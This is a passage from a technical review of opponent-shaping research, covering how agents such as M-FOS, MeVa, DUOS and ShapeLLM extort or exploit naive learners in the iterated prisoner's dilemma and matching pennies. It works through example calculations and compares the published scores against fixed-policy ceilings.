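Adding 2 points to match the worked example's payoffs turns −0.71 into 1.29, which is what a shaper with a ratio of 3 earns from an opponent that always cooperates. If the opponent did always cooperate, it earned about −1.57 on the original scale. Discounting and averaging over the lifetime make this match only approximate, but it suggests that M-FOS extorted its opponent fairly moderately. M-FOS gained somewhat more than half of the 0.5 points that a fixed policy can add to the payoff from mutual cooperation.

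Lu and colleagues also plotted the two players' payoffs under M-FOS's policy. The points fell close to a straight line tilted in M-FOS's favour, which they read as zero-determinant extortion. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, they describe M-FOS as the first learning algorithm, to their knowledge, to discover it. Strictly, M-FOS found an approximation, because *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that the definition requires a precise algebraic relationship between the cooperation probabilities, and a trained network is unlikely to satisfy it exactly. The approximation still has the same practical effect, because the opponent's best reply leaves M-FOS ahead.

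The ordinary naive learner averaged −2.14 against M-FOS, a result that extortion does not fully explain. Under exact extortion, the learner's long-run payoff never falls below P, the payoff for mutual defection, even before it has learned to cooperate. Lu and colleagues therefore attribute part of the result to M-FOS changing its policy to exploit a learner that does not reach its best response in one step.

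### Shapers that must keep one policy

In the analytic experiments by Meulemans and colleagues, the shaper cannot change its policy within a lifetime. Both players have memory-one policies, and the payoffs are those of the worked example. The shaper plays the same five probabilities in every match while the learner, which starts from a random policy, takes its gradient steps. Meulemans and colleagues compute the gradient of the shaper's total return over all the matches by differentiating through all of the learner's updates, and they use it to adjust the shaper's policy between lifetimes.

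The shapers learned to push naive learners into unfair cooperation, even when the shapers started out always defecting. From that starting point, a shaper can improve its return only by sometimes cooperating after a round in which it defected and the learner cooperated. This gives the learner a reason to cooperate.

Meulemans and colleagues tested whether the resulting policies were extortion policies by taking the shapers from 64 runs and searching for the ratio and scale that best matched each one's four conditional probabilities. The formula fitted the learned policies well and 64 random policies badly. Tit-for-tat also fits the formula, so a good fit alone does not show extortion. The unequal payoffs distinguish the learned policies from fair reciprocity.

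Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons not to expect an exact match:

- The formula assumes a game without discounting, while their game has a discount factor of 0.999.
- A zero-determinant policy aims at the payoff once the learner has adapted, while their shapers maximise the return over the whole course of learning.

The first reason should matter little. With a discount factor of 0.999, the policy in the worked example still earns between 2.99 and 3.02 times as much as a full cooperator, depending on how the shaper opens. At 0.96, the discount factor in most of the other experiments, the range is 2.8 to 3.8. The second reason is more important, because a shaper scored on the whole lifetime also benefits from making the learner cooperate sooner. It may therefore settle on a lower ratio, or a policy outside the family, if the learner responds faster to it.

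In another experiment, they trained two agents with a later version of LOLA that looks 20 naive updates ahead, then froze one agent's final policy and trained new, randomly initialised naive learners against it. The frozen policy extorted the new learners into unfair cooperation. LOLA gains only a modest lead when it looks one step ahead, but differentiating through more of the learner's updates can produce an extortion policy.

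Fixed policies have done less well outside the small matrix games. Khan and colleagues tested the Good Shepherd, a shaper without memory that updates only between lifetimes, in "IPD in the Matrix", a grid-world version of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating takes a sequence of moves. The naive learner outscored the Good Shepherd, averaging 24.35 per episode to the shaper's 16.16. Both scored far higher than two naive learners playing each other, which averaged 5.56 each.

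A policy that cannot remember earlier moves has trouble rewarding and punishing them, which may partly explain this result. Lack of memory cannot fully explain it, because a version of M-FOS with memory also scored lower than its learner, 15.49 to 23.88. Extortion is clearest in games where five probabilities completely describe a policy and researchers can calculate its value exactly.

### Meta-Value Learning

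A shaper can also start by extorting the learner and then extort it more severely. Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023), in *Meta-Value Learning*, trained a network that takes the two players' current policies and predicts a discounted sum of the shaper's returns over future matches. After each match, their agent, MeVa, takes a gradient step that raises this predicted sum. MeVa has access to the learner's parameters, as M-FOS does in the small games, but it can only change its own policy gradually.

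Against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, MeVa averaged −0.55 and the learner −2.00. MeVa's score was within 0.05 of the most a fixed policy could get. The extortion was severe, since the learner got almost nothing out of cooperating, but it did the learner practically no harm, because two naive learners playing each other in the same experiments got −1.99.

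To see how MeVa did this, Cooijmans and colleagues paired its policy at successive points in the lifetime with many random policies and plotted the payoffs. MeVa adopted an extortion policy immediately, and the learner began to cooperate. The edge of the plotted region then became nearly vertical, which means that changes in the learner's policy had little effect on its own payoff but a large effect on MeVa's. Cooijmans and colleagues tentatively interpret this second stage as "dynamical exploitation", in which MeVa takes advantage of the learning process itself.

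This sequence fits the trade-off in the ratio. Moderate terms give a defecting learner a clear incentive to cooperate. Once it cooperates, harsher terms earn the shaper more, and the learner's weak gradient makes it slow to stop cooperating. MeVa's score is below the fixed-policy ceiling even though its policy was not fixed, so we cannot tell from a score alone which method a shaper used.

MeVa did worse against LOLA, earning −1.15 to LOLA's −1.03. Cooijmans and colleagues describe MeVa as slightly extorted, but LOLA earned a little less than it would have from mutual cooperation, so the outcome was at most mildly lopsided.

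### A good starting policy is not enough

The M-MAML baseline learns a starting policy and then updates it naively, so it cannot keep a favourable policy. Lu and colleagues found that it generally learned to start close to tit-for-tat. M-MAML averaged −1.25 and its naive opponent −1.28. Both did much better than two ordinary naive learners do against each other, but M-MAML gained almost no advantage over its opponent.

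M-MAML would have difficulty maintaining an extortion policy. Once the learner cooperates in nearly every situation, M-MAML's gradient pushes it to defect more often, because the gradient doesn't include the effect of defecting on the learner's future policy. As M-MAML stops cooperating conditionally, the learner loses its incentive to cooperate. M-FOS and MeVa can avoid this because they account for the learner's later updates when they choose their own.

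Cooijmans and colleagues reran this pairing with their own version of M-MAML, which averaged −1.40 to the learner's −1.52. They call the original M-MAML figures meaningless because Lu and colleagues trained the policy as the first player and then also used it as the second. That is a serious error in matching pennies, where the two players want opposite things, but it does not invalidate the −1.25 and −1.28. The prisoner's dilemma is symmetric, so a policy trained for one side can play the other equally well, as Cooijmans and colleagues note.

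The two sets of results still differ by more than the standard errors of 0.01 and 0.02 in the rerun, possibly because Cooijmans and colleagues used 300 updates and Lu and colleagues used only 100. The extra updates gave naive learning more time to undo the benefit of the good start. In both versions, M-MAML raised the learner's payoff well above −2 but earned less than it would have from mutual cooperation.

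## Exploiting a naive learner in matching pennies

In the prisoner's dilemma, a shaper can reward a learner for cooperating and still keep most of the gains. In matching pennies, every point the shaper wins is a point the learner loses, so the shaper can't reward the learner without losing the same amount. A learner that has reached its best reply never loses on average, because it can always break even by playing heads half the time. The fixed-policy ceiling is therefore 0, and a shaper can profit only while the learner is still adjusting.

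### A learner with a single parameter

Suppose the learner plays heads with probability p, regardless of earlier rounds, and let θ be the log-odds of heads. The shaper wins a round when both coins show the same side. If the shaper plays heads throughout a match, it gains 2p − 1 per round on average. The learner then lowers θ by 2αp(1 − p), where α is the learner's step size, making heads less likely. If the shaper plays tails throughout, it gains 1 − 2p per round on average, and the learner raises θ by the same amount.

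Let the shaper always play the side the learner currently favours. It can work out which side that is, because the learner's last policy and the shaper's own last move completely determine the next step. With α = 1 and a starting log-odds of 1, play goes as follows:

| Match | Learner's log-odds | Chance of heads | Shaper plays | Shaper gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.73 | heads | 0.46 |
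| 2 | 0.61 | 0.65 | heads | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.54 | heads | 0.07 |
| 4 | −0.35 | 0.41 | tails | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.53 | heads | 0.07 |
| 6 | −0.36 | 0.41 | tails | 0.18 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.53 | heads | 0.06 |
| 8 | −0.37 | 0.41 | tails | 0.18 |

After the third match, the learner overshoots the equilibrium, the shaper switches between heads and tails, and the learner overshoots in the other direction. This cycle repeats, but its two turning points drift slowly, and after about twenty matches the shaper plays tails twice in a row before alternating again. Throughout this cycle, the log-odds stays between −0.5 and 0.5, and the shaper averages about 0.12 per match for as long as play continues.

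The step size sets the long-run gain. Near even odds the learner moves by about α/2 each time, so it swings back and forth across a band of that size and sits on average α/4 away from zero. The shaper's gain is about half that distance, or α/8. A tenfold smaller step therefore cuts the steady income tenfold, although the learner also takes much longer to correct its initial bias:

| Step size | Matches before the shaper first switches | Points won by then | Average gain afterwards |
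|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 5.70 | 0.0125 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.46 | about 0.55 |

A more patient shaper might try to lure the learner further off balance before exploiting it. With a small constant step this doesn't pay. The shaper has to lose in order to push the learner away from even odds, and it loses as much on the way out as it wins on the way back. To a close approximation, the most that any shaper can win in T matches is

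(cosh θ₀ − 1)/α + αT/8,

where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine and θ₀ the learner's starting log-odds. The first term is a one-off profit from the learner's initial bias. The second comes entirely from overshooting, and it is the only part that keeps growing.

### Why the shaper has to change sides

A shaper that played heads in every match would win 0.46, 0.29 and 0.07 in the first three, as before. It would then lose 0.17, 0.39 and 0.56 in the next three, which would put it behind overall, and the learner would still be moving towards tails. A milder fixed bias delays the losses but doesn't prevent them, and an even mix wins nothing. Remembering the previous joint action doesn't help a fixed policy either, because the learner can still secure 0 by randomising evenly.

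LOLA and POLA look only one update ahead, which is not enough to exploit the learner. Each seeks a single policy that does well against the updated learner. In the one-parameter game, the best such policy leans only slightly towards the learner's favoured side, because a stronger lean would push the learner to the other side. When the learner's log-odds θ is small, the shaper's average lean (its chance of heads minus its chance of tails) is θ/α, where α is the learning rate. The learner's log-odds then halves after every match, and both players settle at the equilibrium.

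This is close to what Lu and colleagues observed. Against a naive learner, LOLA gradually approached the equilibrium and averaged only 0.02 per round, while M-FOS kept pulling the learner's policy back and forth and averaged 0.20. The POLA variant, which heavily exploited a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, scored 0.00 in the matching pennies tournament of Lee and colleagues. Its thorough optimisation helped where a single policy could both reward the learner and profit from it, but matching pennies has no such policy.

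### Memory within a match and across matches

In the small games, M-FOS can see the learner's policy. A shaper that sees only the moves needs memory to infer the learner's current policy and how it is changing. Khan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of memory. "History" is the record of the current match, which lets an agent respond to the other player's earlier moves and estimate its current policy. "Context" is the record of the whole lifetime so far, which shows how the other player's policy changes from one update to the next.

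SHAPER keeps both in the internal state of its recurrent network, while the Good Shepherd sees at most the previous joint action and plays the same policy in every match.

Khan and colleagues trained SHAPER, the Good Shepherd and M-FOS against naive learners that used PPO. Each lifetime had 100 matches of 100 rounds. SHAPER earned 0.9 per round, leaving the learner with −0.9, and M-FOS earned 0.8. The Good Shepherd earned 0.0, the same as two naive learners playing each other and no more than a fixed policy can earn on average.

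They found the same order in a grid-world version of the game, where players collect coins that set their odds of heads or tails before they interact. SHAPER won 0.14 per episode and M-FOS 0.11, while the Good Shepherd again won nothing. A fixed policy away from the equilibrium can lose once the other player starts learning. When they froze one agent from a trained pair of naive learners and let a new learner adapt to it, the frozen agent averaged −0.17, though results varied considerably between runs.

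Another experiment shows when SHAPER needs to remember earlier matches. Khan and colleagues cleared its internal state after every match, so it could remember only the current one. In matches of two rounds, the cleared agent earned 0.0 and the full agent 0.5. In matches of 100 rounds, both earned 0.5. (They label the cleared agent as lacking history in their results table but describe it as lacking context in the text, which fits the procedure.) Two rounds reveal almost nothing about the learner's policy, so the shaper has to remember earlier matches. In 100 rounds, it can use the first few to find out which side the learner favours and the rest to exploit it.

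The cleared agent applies the same rule in every match, so a learner playing its best reply would hold the agent's score to 0. The agent scored 0.5 in the long matches, so the PPO learner did not reach its best reply.

### What accounts for the different scores

The learner's score in each row is the shaper's with the sign reversed.

| Experiment | Shaper | Shaper earns | Naive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
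| Lu and colleagues | M-FOS | 0.20 | exact gradient, step size 0.1 |
| | LOLA | 0.02 | |
| Khan and colleagues | SHAPER | 0.9 | PPO |
| | M-FOS | 0.8 | |
| | Good Shepherd | 0.0 | |
| Lee and colleagues | M-FOS | 0.47 | exact gradient, step size 1 |
| | M-FOS, history-based | 0.40 | |
| | DUOS | 0.19 | |
| | SHAPER | 0.13 | |
| | POLA variant | 0.00 | |
| | LOLA-OM | −0.02 | |
| *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* | language model | 0.99 | language model with PPO |

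M-FOS's score more than doubled between 2022 and 2026, most likely because the learner's step size was larger. Before the tournament, Lee and colleagues trained M-FOS against the slow learner from the original experiment, and it scored 0.194, close to the published 0.20. In the tournament, it faced a learner with a step size ten times as large. The match format also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of step size.

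The one-parameter game gives a rough estimate of how large the effect could be. Both studies apply the learner's step to the discounted sum of payoffs, which is 25 times the average payoff per round when the discount factor is 0.96. The two step sizes are therefore equivalent to 2.5 and 25 in the example's units. A memory-one learner also spreads each update over its log-odds according to how often each situation occurs. If the four situations after the first round are equally common, each log-odds changes about as much as the example's single log-odds would with steps of 0.6 and 6. In the example, those steps give long-run gains of about 0.08 and 0.55, compared with the measured gains of 0.20 and 0.47.

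The example gets the direction right but clearly underestimates how much M-FOS won from the slow learner. Some of the extra winnings could have come from the learner's random starting policy. M-FOS may also have steered play into a few situations, so the learner took larger steps there.

SHAPER's score fell from 0.9 to 0.13 for a different reason. It had evidently learned to anticipate a particular learning algorithm and did much less well against another. It had trained against a PPO learner, which makes eight gradient steps from sampled play after every match, whereas the tournament learner makes one exact step. Lee and colleagues' shorter match format can explain only a small part of the fall, because after they retrained SHAPER in that format, it scored 0.72 in one seat and 0.76 in the other in checks before the tournament. M-FOS also met an unfamiliar learner, but that learner differed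 mainly in speed, and M-FOS could observe its policy after each match. The history-based version of M-FOS, which observed the 20 joint actions of the last match instead, scored 0.40, which gives a rough idea of how much access to the policy helped.

DUOS can shift each of its log-odds by at most 1 after a match, while the tournament learner may move several units at once. This probably explains much of the difference between DUOS's 0.19 and M-FOS's 0.47.

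How much the shaper wins also depends on how it is trained. In the 2022 experiments, M-FOS won 0.20 when Lu and colleagues trained it with PPO and 0.13 when they used a genetic algorithm. Lee and colleagues got 0.134 with the learning rate printed in the M-FOS paper, and needed the higher rate in its released code to reach 0.194.

The language-model result is not comparable with the others because *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* scored each pair over 100 matches after training had finished, whereas Lu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues averaged over the learner's whole lifetime. A score of 0.99 means that, in a given situation, the learner ended up playing the same side almost every time and the shaper matched it. The score doesn't measure what the shaper earned during training or how long the learner would have taken to escape.

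### Shapers as targets

Shapers also beat agents other than naive learners in this game. After training against each, M-FOS won 0.19 a round from LOLA and 0.22 from M-MAML. In the 2026 tournament, SHAPER had the best average over all opponents, at 0.12, and the naive learner had the worst, at −0.20. M-FOS, which won the most from the naive learner, lost 0.35 a round to SHAPER. An agent that changes its policy in a regular way is predictable, and a suitable opponent can exploit this even if the agent is itself a shaper.

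Lee and colleagues measured this vulnerability by training new opponents to beat DUOS. An opponent that could see DUOS's policy before each match won 0.376 more per round than an equilibrium player would have. They then repeatedly trained such opponents and retrained DUOS against them, which reduced the figure to 0.144 and turned DUOS's small average deficit against M-FOS into a lead. An agent that always played the equilibrium could not be exploited, but it would also win nothing from a naive learner.

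### Which learners can a shaper exploit indefinitely?

Online learning theorists answer this in terms of regret, which is what the best single action would have earned over the whole sequence of play minus what the learner earned. A learner is called no-regret if its regret per round goes to zero as play continues, whatever the other player does.

In matching pennies, this guarantee is enough to stop a shaper from exploiting the learner. Against any sequence of the shaper's moves, always playing heads and always playing tails would have earned the learner totals that sum to 0, so the better of the two would have earned at least 0. The learner's net loss therefore cannot exceed its regret.

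The multiplicative weights algorithm has this property. It keeps a weight for each action and raises or lowers it according to the payoff that action would have earned. If the learner knows the number of rounds in advance, it can set its step size so that its expected regret over 1,000 rounds of matching pennies is at most about 37 points. The naive learner lost about 470 points to M-FOS in a tournament lifetime, which is also 1,000 rounds.

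A gradient learner with a constant step has no such guarantee. In the one-parameter game, its total loss grows by about α/8 per match indefinitely. Knowing the number of matches in advance makes it possible to choose a step small enough to keep the average loss low, but a shaper can keep exploiting a learner with any fixed step.

Gradually reducing the step as a remedy can instead make a log-odds learner easier to exploit. Suppose the step in match k is 1/√k. The shaper deliberately loses the first 2,500 matches, which makes the learner nearly certain to play one side. The learner's gradient is then very small and its steps are much smaller than at the start, so it needs about 7,500 more matches to return to even odds, and it loses heavily in most of them. After 10,000 matches the shaper is ahead by nearly half a point a match, and it can repeat the process over longer and longer periods.

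The same schedule is safe for a learner that applies its gradient steps directly to the probability of heads and keeps that probability between 0 and 1. Martin Zinkevich proved a general no-regret guarantee for this kind of update in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent* (2003). So a learner's safety depends on how it represents its policy as well as on the size of its steps.

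Outside zero-sum games, even a no-regret learner may be exploitable. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that, under mild assumptions, a player facing such a learner can always earn essentially the Stackelberg value. This is the most a player can earn by committing to one strategy when the other player best-responds to it. It is the counterpart of the fixed-policy ceiling, and in matching pennies it is 0.

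The player cannot get more if the learner has only two actions. With three or more, the player can do strictly better in some games against a "mean-based" learner, such as multiplicative weights, which almost never plays an action whose total past payoff is clearly behind the best. The player first lets one of the learner's actions build up a good record, then exploits the learner while that record still outweighs recent losses.

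A stronger property, no swap regret, rules this out. A learner with no swap regret would not have done noticeably better by replacing one action with another every time it played the first. No strategy earns more than the Stackelberg value against such a learner in the long run.

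## Extraction by a changing policy in the prisoner's dilemma

A shaper with a fixed policy has to leave the learner at least as well off as mutual defection, or the learner's best reply is to stop cooperating. A shaper that changes its policy between matches can get around this limit. It rewards cooperation until the learner cooperates reliably, then defects for a while. Because the learner is always one match behind, the shaper can go back to rewarding cooperation before the learner has adjusted.

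### Rewarding and defecting in turn

Suppose again that the learner cooperates with a single probability q, regardless of earlier rounds, and that the payoffs are 0, −1, −2 and −3. We ignore the first round and discounting. If the shaper plays tit-for-tat, both players earn −2 + q, so the learner gains by cooperating more. If the shaper always defects, it earns −2 + 2q and the learner earns −2 − q, so the learner gains by cooperating less. Each match raises the learner's log-odds of cooperating by αq(1 − q) if the shaper plays tit-for-tat, and lowers them by the same amount if it always defects.

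With a step size α of 6 and a learner that starts at even odds, play could go as follows:

| Match | Learner cooperates | Shaper plays | Shaper earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | tit-for-tat | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| 2 | 82% | tit-for-tat | −1.18 | −1.18 |
| 3 | 92% | tit-for-tat | −1.08 | −1.08 |
| 4 | 95% | defection | −0.11 | −2.95 |
| 5 | 93% | tit-for-tat | −1.07 | −1.07 |
| 6 | 95% | defection | −0.10 | −2.95 |
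| 7 | 94% | tit-for-tat | −1.06 | −1.06 |
| 8 | 95% | defection | −0.09 | −2.95 |

Over matches 5 to 8, the learner averages about −2.01, slightly less than it would get from mutual defection, and the shaper averages −0.58. Yet the learner keeps cooperating and even becomes slightly more cooperative, because its log-odds of cooperating change less the closer it is to certain cooperation. They therefore fall less after a match in which the shaper defects than they rise after a match in which the shaper plays tit-for-tat.

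If the learner's steps are small, this difference disappears, and each match of defection cancels one match of tit-for-tat. The shaper can then defect in only half the matches, so it earns at most −0.5, the midpoint between −1 and 0. This is also the fixed-policy ceiling for these payoffs. Against this simple learner, switching policies beats the ceiling in the long run only if α is above roughly 6. The ceiling is easier to beat over a short stretch, because a shaper near the end of a lifetime can defect continuously when it no longer needs the learner's future cooperation.

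Large steps make the learner much more vulnerable. With a step size of 25, one match of tit-for-tat raises its cooperation from 50% to 99.8%. Its gradient is then so small that the shaper can defect for more than 20 matches before the learner's cooperation falls below 90%. The naive learners in the main experiments often behave more like the learner with a step size of 6, because they spread each update over several log-odds.

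### M-FOS over a lifetime

Lu and colleagues found this kind of sequence when they plotted the payoffs available to a naive learner at several points in a lifetime against M-FOS. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperative enough. It then switched repeatedly between a policy close to extortion and one that defected, and the learner's policy swung back and forth in response.

Because the payoffs are additive, we can calculate how often each player cooperated from the average scores of −0.51 for M-FOS and −2.14 for the learner. The learner cooperated about 95% of the time and M-FOS about 40%. These percentages weight early rounds more heavily. At the fixed-policy ceiling, the learner would always cooperate and the shaper would cooperate half the time. M-FOS therefore cooperated less in return than a fixed policy would have to in order to keep cooperation the learner's best reply.

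M-FOS's score is just below the ceiling of −0.5, partly because the average includes the early matches in which it was building up cooperation. When Lee and colleagues reran the experiment with two training seeds, M-FOS averaged −0.476 and −0.474, slightly above the ceiling, and the learner averaged about −2.17. Because M-FOS exceeded the ceiling by so little, the learner's score is clearer evidence of a changing policy, as it is below the −2 that mutual defection gives.

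The outcome also depends on how Lu and colleagues trained the meta-policy. The published scores come from PPO. With a genetic algorithm, M-FOS averaged −0.745 and the learner −1.69, which implies that M-FOS cooperated about 62% of the time. This is still extraction, but the learner did better than the −1.98 it would have averaged against another naive learner. M-FOS gained about four times as much over mutual defection as the learner did, which matches an extortion ratio of 4. Against LOLA, M-FOS exploited its opponent when trained with the genetic algorithm (−0.73 for M-FOS and −2.09 for LOLA), but the two nearly reached mutual cooperation when it was trained with PPO (−1.03 and −1.02).

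In the later tournament, where the payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, M-FOS earned 3.88 and the learner earned 1.08, slightly above the mutual-defection payoff of 1. These payoffs make it harder to push the learner below that level, because each round of mutual cooperation gives it 2 points more than mutual defection, but only 1 point more in the original game. A learner that always cooperates falls below the mutual-defection payoff only if the shaper defects in more than two thirds of the rounds, compared with more than half in the original game.

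### DUOS: shaping through small changes

DUOS achieved a more lopsided result in the same tournament with less information about the learner. After each match, its update network receives four numbers for each of the five situations a memory-one player can face: the share of rounds spent there, an estimate of how often the opponent cooperated there, DUOS's own probability of cooperating, and its average reward. A recurrent memory carries information from one match to the next. Each update can shift the log-odds of cooperating by at most 1, so DUOS needs at least five matches to go from 90% cooperation to 10% in a given situation.

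To train the rule, Lee and colleagues added random noise to its shifts and played four lifetimes from each pair of starting policies. They then adjusted the network towards shifts that led to higher returns afterwards than those in the other three lifetimes. The training objective combines average returns over the first 10, 25, 50 and 100 updates, which favours rules that work quickly by giving early matches extra weight.

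In the first stage of training, naive learners and copies of DUOS each had 40% of the weight, and players that almost always cooperated or almost always defected had the remaining 20%. Lee and colleagues then ran six more rounds that included exploiting opponents, as in matching pennies. They computed DUOS's training score from both players' exact policies, so DUOS is restricted to its own experience only after training.

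At the start of a tournament lifetime, DUOS and the naive learner each cooperated in about half the rounds. In the last of the 50 matches, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. Over the whole lifetime, DUOS averaged 3.96 points per round and the learner 0.90. This is extraction, and it left the learner worse off than it would have been against another naive learner. Two naive learners must average at least 1 point each, because every outcome of a round gives the players at least 2 points in total.

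No other method in the tournament pushed the naive learner below 1. SHAPER earned 3.53 and left the learner with 1.57, but these scores may understate SHAPER's ability because Lee and colleagues' version fell slightly short of its target in a check before the tournament. The history-based version of M-FOS earned 3.13 and left the learner with 1.83.

### The frozen-policy control

DUOS might have done well simply because it ended up with a good extortion policy. To check this, Lee and colleagues took DUOS's policy from the last match of each lifetime and played it unchanged from the first match onwards. The learner started from the same policy as in the original lifetime and updated in the same way. They ran the comparison for five training seeds, with 128 lifetimes each.

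| Measure | DUOS keeps changing | Final policy from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's cooperation, last match | 92.9% | 14.1% |
| DUOS earns, last match | 4.387 | 1.371 |
| DUOS earns, whole lifetime | 3.961 | 1.421 |
| Learner earns, whole lifetime | 0.900 | 1.145 |

The learner's cooperation fell by 78.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 75.4 to 82.3), and it fell in all five seeds. The learner also did better against the frozen policy, because it learned to defect.

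The control isolates the effect of DUOS's earlier policies and their order. The final policy works only against a learner that those earlier policies have made cooperative. Early rewards probably push the fast tournament learner close to certain cooperation, where its gradient is weak, so a harsh policy can then exploit it for many matches. Against a learner with a fresh random policy, the same harsh policy makes defection attractive from the start.

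The control does not rule out that a fixed policy could also earn 3.96, which is below this game's fixed-policy ceiling of about 4.33. It also does not show how closely DUOS tracks the individual learner, because DUOS would pass this test even if it made roughly the same sequence of changes against every naive learner. Replaying the sequence from one lifetime against a learner with a different starting policy would test this. DUOS does respond to its opponent to some extent, since it settles into cooperation with copies of itself.

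### ShapeLLM: one language model shaping another

ShapeLLM, the method in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, applies the same idea to two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open language model from Google. PPO trains a separate set of weights for each copy and leaves the original model unchanged. Each model makes a move by producing a single token, such as "C" or "D", and receives a penalty if the token isn't a legal move.

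A lifetime consists of five matches of 20 rounds, with five games running in parallel. The learner therefore makes five updates, each on 100 rounds, for every update the shaper makes. The shaper's prompt also includes a running count of how often each joint outcome has occurred since the lifetime began, which gives the shaper a memory of earlier matches.

The appendix gives the prisoner's dilemma payoffs as 4, 3, 1 and 0. Two naive learners ended in mutual defection and earned 1.00 each. Averaged over five seeds, a shaper earned 3.96 against a naive learner, which earned 0.10. These scores, like those in matching pennies, come from play after training. They imply that the learner cooperated in over 99% of rounds and the shaper in about 3%.

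ShapeLLM's training went through three phases. Both models started out fairly cooperative, so the shaper did not have to teach cooperation from scratch. The shaper first sharply reduced its own cooperation, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally lowered it slowly until it was defecting almost all the time. M-FOS changes its policy within one lifetime, whereas ShapeLLM's phases span a training run of 200 to 300 epochs.

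An ablation tested whether the shaper succeeded only because its prompt contained more information. It gave one of two naive learners running counts of the outcomes in the current match. Both players still ended in mutual defection, earning 1.00 each, so extra information within a match was not enough to explain the shaper's success.

The ablation leaves several other differences between a shaper and a naive learner. The shaper keeps its counts across matches, optimises its return over a whole lifetime, and updates a fifth as often. In this experiment, its learning rate was also a tenth of the naive learner's, and PPO limited its updates much more tightly. A player that changes slowly gives a faster learner time to adapt to it, which resembles committing to a policy. A comparison with an equally slow naive learner would have separated the advantage due to the shaper's objective from that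 due to the difference in speed.

### Does the learner's starting policy matter?

A language model's initial behaviour depends on which letters stand for the two actions. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* used this to create learners with different starting policies. It chose the pairs of capital letters, out of 325, that produced initial cooperation rates closest to 75%, 50% and 25%, and trained a separate shaper against each learner.

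| Learner's initial cooperation | Shaper earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|
| about 75% | 3.99 | 0.01 |
| about 50% | 3.95 | 0.04 |
| about 25% | 3.98 | 0.07 |

The learner's starting policy affected the course of training more than it affected the final scores. The shaper reduced its cooperation sooner and further against learners that started out more cooperative. It had to reward the less cooperative learners for longer before it could exploit them.

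These learners varied less than their average cooperation rates suggest. The most important situation for an exploiting shaper is when the learner has just cooperated and the shaper has defected. In that situation, the three learners initially cooperated again with probabilities of 89%, 87% and 75%. Even the learner labelled 25% usually kept cooperating after being exploited, so the experiment did not include a learner that reliably retaliated.

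The shapers' training settings also differed between opponents, so the results show that a suitably tuned shaper can exploit each of these learners, but not that one trained shaper can exploit all of them.

Changing the prompt had a larger effect. When the prompt presented the payoffs as a table, the shaper earned 3.50 and the learner 0.53. The paper attributes the smaller gap to the shaper's starting policy, since the shaper had succeeded against learners with various starting policies. Listing the actions in reverse order made both models cooperate almost all the time at first, and some pairs then never changed their behaviour. This was solved by adding an entropy bonus early in training, which rewards a policy for staying unpredictable. The shaper then earned 3.99 and the learner 0.02.

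### How the scores compare with the ceiling

With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a fixed policy can score at most about 3.67. ShapeLLM and DUOS both scored 3.96, but in different games and over different periods.

| Shaper and experiment | Period | Shaper earns | Learner earns | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS, Lu and colleagues | whole lifetime | −0.51 | −2.14 | −0.50 |
| M-FOS, rerun by Lee and colleagues | whole lifetime | −0.48, −0.47 | −2.17, −2.18 | −0.50 |
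| M-FOS, tournament | whole lifetime | 3.88 | 1.08 | 4.33 |
| DUOS, tournament | whole lifetime | 3.96 | 0.90 | 4.33 |
| DUOS, tournament | last match | 4.39 | about 0.56 | 4.33 |
| ShapeLLM | after training | 3.96 | 0.10 | 3.67 |

The learner's 0.56 in DUOS's last match follows from the two players' cooperation rates and DUOS's payoff. DUOS averages below the ceiling over its lifetime but scores slightly above it in the last match, after it has given up payoff to get the learner to cooperate. ShapeLLM's score is also a final result, so DUOS's last match is a better comparison for it than the lifetime averages.

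ShapeLLM exceeds its ceiling by much more than the others do, which means that its learner was far from its best reply.

### Why does the language-model learner keep cooperating?

The learner makes hundreds of updates without learning that defecting would earn it a higher reward. Slow learning is unlikely to be the reason, since its learning rate is ten times the shaper's.

A lack of exploration is a better explanation. PPO learns from the actions a player takes. At the cooperation rate implied by the final scores, the learner would defect about once in 400 rounds, or once every four updates. Most updates would contain no example of what happens when it defects, and the learner's training had no entropy bonus to encourage it to try defecting. The pairs that stayed stuck in near-certain cooperation under the reversed prompt show that this can happen with these models.

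The run with the payoff table fits this explanation less well. Its average scores imply that the learner still defected in about 12% of rounds, which should have given it enough examples. But the five seeds could have differed, with some learners defecting often and others almost never.

PPO training of language models usually includes a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's output moves away from that of the original model. Here it could encourage the learner to keep cooperating, because the original model tends to cooperate even after being exploited. But two naive learners with the same penalty learned to defect every time, so it can't be the whole explanation. At its starting weight of 0.2, the penalty for going from 89% cooperation to near-certain defection would be about 0.44 a round, less than the 1 point the learner would gain. (The comparison is rough, because the training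 also rescales rewards and adjusts the weight of the penalty over time.)

It also matters whether the learner is reset between lifetimes. M-FOS and DUOS face a new, randomly initialised learner in each lifetime, so they have to win its cooperation every time. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* describes initialising both players at the start of training and mentions no reset between lifetimes. If the learner keeps its weights, the shaper can use the whole training run to lead a single learner towards near-certain cooperation and then exploit its failure to explore. The final score would then show how far one learner can be led, but not whether the trained shaper could do the same to a new one.

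Two further tests would help separate these explanations. The first is to freeze the trained shaper and keep training the learner with an entropy bonus. If the learner soon began to defect, lack of exploration would be the main reason it had kept cooperating. The second is to pair the frozen shaper with a newly initialised learner. This would show whether the shaper can get a learner to cooperate again or, like DUOS's final policy, profits only from a learner already trained to cooperate.

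## Chicken and Stag Hunt: how payoffs decide who gains

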